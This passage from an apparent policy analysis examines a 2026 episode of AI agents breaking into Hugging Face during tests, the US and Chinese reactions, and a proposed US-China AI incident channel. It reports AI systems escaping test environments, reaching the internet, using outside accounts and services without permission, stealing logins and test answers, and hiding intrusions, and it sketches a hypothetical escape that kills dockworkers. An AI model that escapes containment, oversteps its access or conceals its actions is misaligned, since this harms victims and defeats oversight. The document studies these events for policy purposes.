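Anthropic also disclosed that summer three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports that 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about these cases on 10 August, while 29 wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face. The Office of Representative Casar says in the letter asking for hearings that Anthropic failed to notice the break-ins for months. Anthropic had already reported in April that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had broken out of its test environment and reached the internet. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, points out that this model emailed one of the company's researchers, whereas OpenAI's agents told nobody. The escape contributed to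 Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests involved two countries. On 4 August the institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice used real outside accounts and services without permission, although their task didn't require it. This account comes from a letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Representative Casar. The letter also mentions another incident, found by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI.

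Neither the British nor the American government seems to have blamed the other, although the institute belongs to the British government and an American politician looking for a foreign culprit could have accused it of letting an AI loose on other people's accounts. Casar's letter lists the GPT-5.6 Sol cases among OpenAI's failures, even though the British agency was running the tests. Allies get the benefit of the doubt, as Britain did from Americans in the survey experiments on cyberattacks. The institute also disclosed only two such actions, which put little strain on the alliance.

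The accidents involved models from two developers, in tests run by different organizations, which makes it harder to blame the intrusion on one careless company. In the extension of Tan's model, a government that believes all such systems share a flaw has much less reason to hurry than one that blames its rival's laboratory. The summer's evidence suggests a shared flaw, but all these models were American, so a Chinese official could still conclude that the problem was limited to American AI.

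### Chinese coverage and what it says about policy

According to a ChinaTalk article that translates much of the Chinese reaction, OpenAI and the outside investigators both published Chinese translations of their reports, so Chinese readers had access to both accounts from the start.

Three days after the reports, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a sober account that drew heavily on them. The newspaper repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning, stressed that nobody had told the agents to attack, and asked how to detect such behaviour and stop agents from making one another more dangerous. It neither mocked the Americans nor suggested any policy. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state newspaper gave such prominence to a story with little connection to China.

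The paper also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry. Huang wanted companies to use AI to watch for attacks by AI, and to treat every agent as a possible "insider threat" with limited access. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company Qihoo 360, gave similar advice. He was struck by the agents' persistence, since they don't get tired after a few hundred failures as a human hacker does. He told his followers that the main lesson was not that Chinese models beat American ones.

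Chinese state media and others presented the incident as a success for Chinese AI. *Anquan Neican*, which ChinaTalk describes as a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better at cyber defence. State-run channels on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one for help. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day".

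That claim is exaggerated. Hugging Face's disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack from its logs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found no evidence in the two reports of 26 August that open models had provided much defence during the attack. The confusion extended beyond China. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model had helped to contain the attack very quickly, and many American headlines repeated the idea.

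ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered such coverage, because Chinese editors know that patriotism attracts readers. Still, the praise fits the government's goal of getting other countries to adopt Chinese open models. The hashtags were probably popular boasting that officials were happy to encourage.

An essay published on 30 August by *Yuyuan Tantian*, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, is better evidence of official thinking. ChinaTalk regards the channel as an authoritative outlet for Beijing's views, and the essay appeared about a month before Trump and Xi were due to meet. It is mainly about Anthropic, which it portrays as a tool of Washington's arms race and as a company that believes its own safety standards are the world's. It calls this combination an "American disease". It accuses the United States of calling cheap, open Chinese models safety threats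 when they are only competition, and calls for a "scientific definition that both sides can accept".

The essay objects to an American company deciding what counts as danger, without denying that AI can be dangerous. This is close to Hobson and Corry's worry about a few powerful interests speaking for humanity. The objection has some force, since several American proposals to restrict Chinese models would also help American companies sell their own. But an official outlet can make the same argument to avoid any limits, and the essay does not specify which limits China would accept.

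None of this was a new policy. A government can share both the science ministry newspaper's view of the agents as a technical danger and the broadcaster's view of American control of the definition as a political danger. ChinaTalk concludes that Beijing understands that such cyber threats will eventually reach China but does not yet feel much urgency. It cites Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, who expects the country to act seriously only when it sees AI safety as a domestic problem, much as it did with climate policy.

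### Common danger, interdependence or recklessness

Chatham House, the British research institute, made the case most clearly that the intrusion was a danger to everyone. It argued on 24 July that where a model comes from is a poor guide to how to govern it. That same week, the UK AI Security Institute had found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. Chatham House added that the American plan to examine models before release would not have helped, because the accident happened inside the laboratory before any examination was due. It wanted Britain to offer other countries its skill in testing models.

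This reading fits the evidence best, but it has an obvious political weakness, because a British institute was recommending that the world rely on something Britain is good at. It also leaves open the difficult question of access. Testing a model inside a rival's laboratory before release would require far more access than either Washington or Beijing has offered the other, and the old dispute about nuclear inspection suggests they might resist.

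Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Justin Sherman emphasized how much the United States and China depend on each other (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). An American model had attacked an American company, which then turned to a Chinese model for help. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented this. Sherman accepted that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws that an attacker could use, but he wanted officials to judge models by evidence about particular uses instead of by nationality.

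Sherman's point against a ban is sound, but it depends on American models being too restricted for some defensive work, which American companies could change. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. If such access became routine, defenders would have less need of GLM-5.2. Using GLM-5.2 also did not involve cooperation with China. Hugging Face downloaded and ran it without asking anyone in Beijing, which was much of its appeal.

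People drew different lessons from that choice of software. Sacks wanted fewer safeguards on American models, and Sherman wanted Americans to keep access to Chinese ones. The Democratic senators thought it gave China an opening that clearer American rules might close, and Xinhua saw it as a Chinese success. Each already had a similar view of AI policy before July, so the accident seems mostly to have given them new examples to support it.

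A third reading was that the accident proved a rival reckless. Some Chinese commentators described it as another case of dangerous American AI out of control. In the United States, the attorneys general and Hawley made a similar charge, but against a company rather than a country. The facts support their charge fairly well, since OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. They do not show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones. No Chinese developer has published anything as detailed about its own accidents, so the United States can easily look more dangerous because its companies disclose more.

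### A counterfactual: the same intrusion by a Chinese model

Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. No evidence can settle this counterfactual, but earlier cases suggest where he is right and where he may be exaggerating.

Attribution would probably have taken longer if a Chinese company had been responsible. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and help from outside specialists, but did not publicly identify the culprit until OpenAI came forward. A Chinese company might have kept quiet for fear of American sanctions or its own government. American agencies might then have traced the agent to servers in China without knowing whether a laboratory, a criminal or the army was using them.

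If the company had confessed, few people in Washington would have believed that it had lost control of a test. Delangue could accept OpenAI's explanation within hours because he knew OpenAI and was already working with it. American intelligence did not believe the first Soviet death toll from Chernobyl, although the figure was correct. Three American researchers would also be unlikely to spend six days in a Beijing laboratory reading its AI agents' reasoning.

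Schneier also asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, was convicted, but he had released it on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended a break-in. Prosecutors might have been more willing to assume intent if the company had been Chinese. In 2014 they charged Chinese officers with hacking, although they had little hope of putting them on trial.

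The timing would also have mattered. In the week of Kimi K3, some officials already wanted to restrict Chinese models. As Kingdon would have predicted, they could have used a Chinese agent's intrusion into an American company's servers to justify those restrictions. A ban on Chinese models, or sanctions on the company that developed the agent, would have become much more likely.

An international crisis is less certain. GTG-1002 was a deliberate spying campaign, and it led to little beyond a hearing. Within two weeks of the announcement, the House committee invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Its members wrote to OpenAI over Hugging Face about as quickly. An accident in which an AI stole test answers would have been less serious than that campaign in most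 ways. Trump was also preparing to meet Xi in September, and American start-ups wanted to keep using cheap Chinese models. On the other hand, an AI acting without orders is more frightening than an ordinary spy, and GTG-1002 used an American model, which was an advantage for Beijing.

China's response would be just as uncertain if an American model attacked a Chinese company. *Science and Technology Daily* could report calmly on an American model that attacked an American company. If OpenAI's agents had searched Alibaba's servers for test answers, the Chinese press would have had a Chinese victim to write about, and Beijing might have called the test a cover story for an attack by American intelligence.

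OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion almost by chance, when it asked another American company to cancel some stolen login details. A Chinese developer in the same position would have had to decide whether to contact an American victim while Washington was debating a ban on Chinese models. In July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had no dedicated channel for reporting such accidents to each other.

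## The US–China channel for AI incidents, September to December 2026

About ten weeks after the intrusion, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Each announced it in a single sentence. By early December 2026 neither appeared to have said publicly that the channel was working.

### From New York to Shenzhen

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. They mostly discussed trade, but Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had also proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI. They kept American limits on chip exports out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI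 incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The White House published a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese government published its own list of outcomes the next day. The two documents' passages on AI are nearly identical, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

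| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The Trump administration applies the term to all AI, so the difference should not matter much. It could matter if a government tried to avoid reporting an accident by arguing that an ordinary model was not super intelligence.

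*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily Online, 2026) contains the full Chinese list, with the AI channel seventh. According to the list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

A week later, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a process for each country to notify the other if something went wrong with AI, and that he thought Beijing would agree (Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He had already proposed a mechanism in New York, and both governments had announced a channel. The most likely explanation for this second proposal is that they had agreed in September to have a channel and had left the procedure for later.

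The channel still had no procedure in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments would compare ways of testing models before release. He gave no starting date and did not explain how alerts would be handled.

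Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but does not describe them.

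The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters account of the interview, does not mention the incident channel. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue promised for November in both texts. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

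### What the agreement leaves undefined

Neither text defines "incident". In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fit the November description, because the models were American. It is less clear whether it would fit the September one, because the only known victims were companies.

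A military episode from the spring of 2026 is harder to classify because no AI escaped or attacked anything. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when officials found that AI had written part of the report. The claim about the cargo was a chatbot's mistake, and it brought American forces closer to a clash with China than OpenAI's agents did. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to report such a mistake to Beijing voluntarily.

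The governments have not named the offices that will send and receive messages. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but it does not defend American networks or command American forces. If a message about a cyberattack went to the Treasury, an official there would have to find someone at another agency who understood it, and then someone with the authority to reply. Officials in Beijing could face the same problem.

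The United States and China also have not set a deadline for answering messages. The military hotline they have had since 2008 allows 48 hours for a reply, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). A 48-hour wait would be too long in an incident involving software that can copy itself in minutes.

The most important gap is that neither of the two texts on AI requires a state to report its own accidents, a duty the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does impose. Even a willing government can report only what its country's AI laboratories have noticed and disclosed, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its models had attacked another company.

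### Whether the summer's accidents prompted it

The sentences announcing the channel give no reason for it. The best evidence about motive is Bessent's October interview, in which he said the talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and others who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent also said that the Chinese had not realized how powerful their own open models were, and that they had been alerted partly by an incident in which Kimi, Moonshot's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

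Bessent's account is direct testimony that an AI incident influenced the Chinese government, but it comes from a US official. It also supported his argument at the time that Chinese models were dangerous because anyone can use them "without guardrails". No Chinese official is known to have publicly confirmed it.

Only timing links the Hugging Face intrusion to Bessent's proposal, which he made two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The talk of uncontrolled agents makes a connection plausible. But people had been suggesting such a channel for years, including the players in RAND's 2025 exercises, and a summit gives officials a reason to want something to announce. In Kingdon's terms, the accidents may have helped open a policy window for an idea that was already available.

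The same administration resisted slowing AI development, largely for fear of China. In June Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump said that a slowdown would help China catch up, and dismissed worries about safety as a "hoax". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent was less consistent than Trump in opposing a slowdown. When Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said that they "should slow down".

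The administration's positions are compatible because the channel does not restrain either country's laboratories. That probably explains why both governments could accept it so quickly. The 1963 hotline had the same attraction. On the three-part test, Bessent named "common threats" and the measure was mutual, but its purpose was to manage a rivalry that both governments meant to continue.

### What a message could do in each case

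A channel would be most useful after a laboratory accident. The country where it happened could warn the other before the harm spread, identify the accounts and servers the AI agents were using, and explain how to stop the agents. It could also admit responsibility privately before its spokesmen issued a denial.

After a deliberate attack, the attacker would probably use the channel to deny responsibility, as governments nearly always do after cyberattacks. A denial might give the attacker more time, since the victim could wait for more information before responding. The victim could still use the channel to state what it knew and what it would do if the attack continued. Both sides could also try to keep the conflict limited, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did with slower communications in 1962.

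If nobody could trace the disaster to its source, each government could say that the agents were not its own and share what its investigators had found. Sharing these findings would be very useful if both countries were victims, because each would see servers and targets that the other could not. But two denials would not prove that neither country was responsible, and a government that already suspected the other might take a vague answer as a confession.

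*Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes a more specific version that two experts proposed just before the September summit. The two, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, take part in a dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline, which neither government has publicly endorsed. He worries that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

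The last of those answers may be the most valuable, because it is the one officials could honestly give within an hour. It commits them to nothing, so they might not need their leaders' permission to send it.

Jiang would also forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems or on strategically important infrastructure. These rules would reduce the number of accidents but complicate attribution. If both countries have promised that a person approves every attack, a country's claim that its system malfunctioned becomes harder to believe. The shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang requests would help, since otherwise each country could use the phrase for very different amounts of supervision.

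### The first 72 hours after an accident

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing AI agents and loses control of them. The agents look for computing power, get into the software that runs the cranes at the Port of Los Angeles, and make one drop a container, killing three dockworkers. They then spread to other ports. The table compares how the crisis would unfold with no channel and with one that works well.

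| Hours | Without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 12** | Americans trace the agents to an account with a Chinese address. The company realizes that its agents have escaped and tells only its lawyers. | The same |
| **12 to 24** | Someone leaks the address, and senators call the deaths an attack. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless. | Washington asks whether the agents are Chinese and how to stop them. Beijing replies that it is investigating, and questions its companies. |
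| **24 to 48** | American cyber forces break into servers in China to stop the agents. Chinese defenders see a foreign attack. | The company confesses to Beijing, which passes on the account names and a way to shut the agents down. |
| **48 to 72** | Beijing learns the truth but has already denied it. Both governments consider retaliation. | The agents stop. Americans demand compensation and sanctions on the company. |

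Americans are angry in both columns, and reasonably so. But with the channel, the president learns of the probable accident before approving an operation against Chinese networks.

He would still have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could also claim that a private test had gone wrong. The account names and the shutdown method would help, because American engineers could check them within hours. OpenAI and Hugging Face established responsibility in a similar way, by comparing stolen login details. But a suspicious adviser could argue that the Chinese knew how to stop the agents because they had been directing them.

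The right-hand column also depends on three generous assumptions: the Hangzhou company notices within half a day, though OpenAI took more than a week; it tells its government, though it has reason to fear punishment in both countries; and Beijing answers. If the company noticed nothing for nine days, Beijing could truthfully reply that it knew of no such test, and Washington would later consider that reply a lie.

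### Unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023

Chinese officials did not answer promptly in the best-known crisis of this kind. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. American diplomats and officers spent hours telephoning Chinese officials who did not pick up. About twelve hours passed before the American ambassador got a meeting at the Chinese foreign ministry.

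By then Chinese officials were blaming the American pilot for turning into the fighter. The Americans said Wang had flown too close, as he had on earlier flights. China held the crew for eleven days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for landing without clearance. Each government described the letter to its public in the way that suited it.

The two countries already had a telephone link, since Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had agreed in 1997 to create a direct secure line. Western specialists usually explain the silence by China's system of government, in which officials would have risked their careers by speaking before the leadership had settled its position. Chinese leaders also depended on the armed forces for information, and the armed forces had a reason to blame the Americans. An AI channel would face the same difficulty if the person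 answering it had to wait for permission to speak.

China's silence in 2023 was more deliberate. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Chinese officials said the United States had used force and so had failed to create a proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had cut several military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and did not restore them until Joe Biden met Xi in November 2023.

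China refused a call over the balloon, but the day before the United States shot it down, China's foreign ministry had said publicly that it was a civilian weather balloon blown off course and expressed regret. American officials thought it was a spy balloon and did not believe the explanation. The Pentagon later said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country. An adviser might well recall this episode when a message arrived claiming that some Chinese AI agents had escaped by accident.

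In the Los Angeles example, the most doubtful step is Beijing's reply between hours 12 and 24. A reply would be less likely if the United States had already struck Chinese servers, since Beijing's refusal in 2023 followed the use of force, so Washington would do better to call before acting.

Americans might not answer promptly either. If an American laboratory's AI agents shut down hospitals in Shanghai, the laboratory's lawyers would advise it to admit nothing, and a White House that had been calling Chinese models the dangerous ones would be reluctant to contradict itself.

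Officials would be more likely to answer a message on the AI channel if both sides used it regularly. Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour, so each government knew someone was at the other end. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange routine notices about subjects such as missile launches. When Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. An AI channel that carried minor, routine reports every week would give officials on both sides practice at answering, and some evidence about whether the other side reported honestly.

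### Evidence that both governments could believe

A channel does not prove that the messages sent through it are true. One remedy is a joint investigation, which the two countries have done at least once. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. After weeks of argument, Saudi officials searched the ship in a Saudi port with American technical advisers and Chinese representatives present, and found no such chemicals. The United States accepted the result but would not apologize.

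The *Yinhe* search succeeded because China wanted to clear its name and had nothing to hide on the ship, whereas a leading AI laboratory always has secrets to protect. The search also took place about a month after the accusation, and one that late could not affect the first 72 hours of an AI crisis. In those hours, either government could use a channel to ask the other to preserve evidence for a later investigation.

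*Stateless Attribution* (2017), by John Davis and colleagues at RAND, proposes an international consortium of independent experts, with no governments as members, to investigate major cyberattacks. Such a body might be more credible than an American intelligence agency, but it would be worse at finding out who gave the orders, since that evidence usually comes from spying.

Independent investigators can also lose access once they blame a powerful country or its ally. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint body to determine who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017.

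A third idea is to agree in advance on what laboratories must record, much as airliners carry flight recorders. Under one method, a laboratory would keep a log of everything its agents do. Every hour, a program would turn the log into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the log changes. The laboratory would send only the hash to a neutral body abroad, which would learn nothing about the log's contents. After an accident, the laboratory would hand over the log for the hours in question, and investigators would calculate the hash again. If the two hashes matched, nobody had altered the log since the laboratory sent the first one.

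This would help an honest laboratory show that an incident was an accident. It would do little to expose an attacker, who could run the operation on machines that keep no log, or write false entries from the start. It also matters who holds the record. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, Soviet searchers recovered its flight recorders within months, and the Soviet government hid them. The UN's aviation agency could confirm that the airliner had strayed off course by mistake only after Russia released the recorders in the early 1990s.

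The main objection to all these schemes is that they expose secrets. In 2001 the American crew tried to destroy their equipment before Chinese soldiers boarded the plane. China then kept the aircraft for three months and returned it in pieces. The plane was physical evidence of the collision, but it was also a valuable source of intelligence. An AI laboratory's logs could be even more valuable, because they might reveal customers' private data or unknown flaws that the agents had found in common software.

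Agents' written reasoning would be especially sensitive. METR and Redwood could judge why OpenAI's agents had attacked because the company let them read the agents' reasoning. But a large collection of a leading model's reasoning would also be useful for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of distillation, and they would be very unlikely to give such material to a Chinese investigator. The accusing government also has intelligence sources to protect.

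Arms inspection rules partly address this problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may cover equipment and remove papers unrelated to the inspection if it makes a reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts in other ways. A member can also demand an inspection of another member's territory at short notice, but none seems to have done so, perhaps because each fears a demand in return.

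Investigators of an AI accident could learn a good deal from a few records: the instructions people gave the agents, the accounts the agents used, and when the laboratory noticed the escape and tried to stop it. A neutral expert could read the instructions and report only whether they named the victim. If the laboratory were Chinese, the United States would probably still suspect that the real orders were somewhere else, and China would probably suspect the same if the laboratory were American. But these records would be much less useful to a competitor than a model or its reasoning, and the two governments could agree on their format before an accident.
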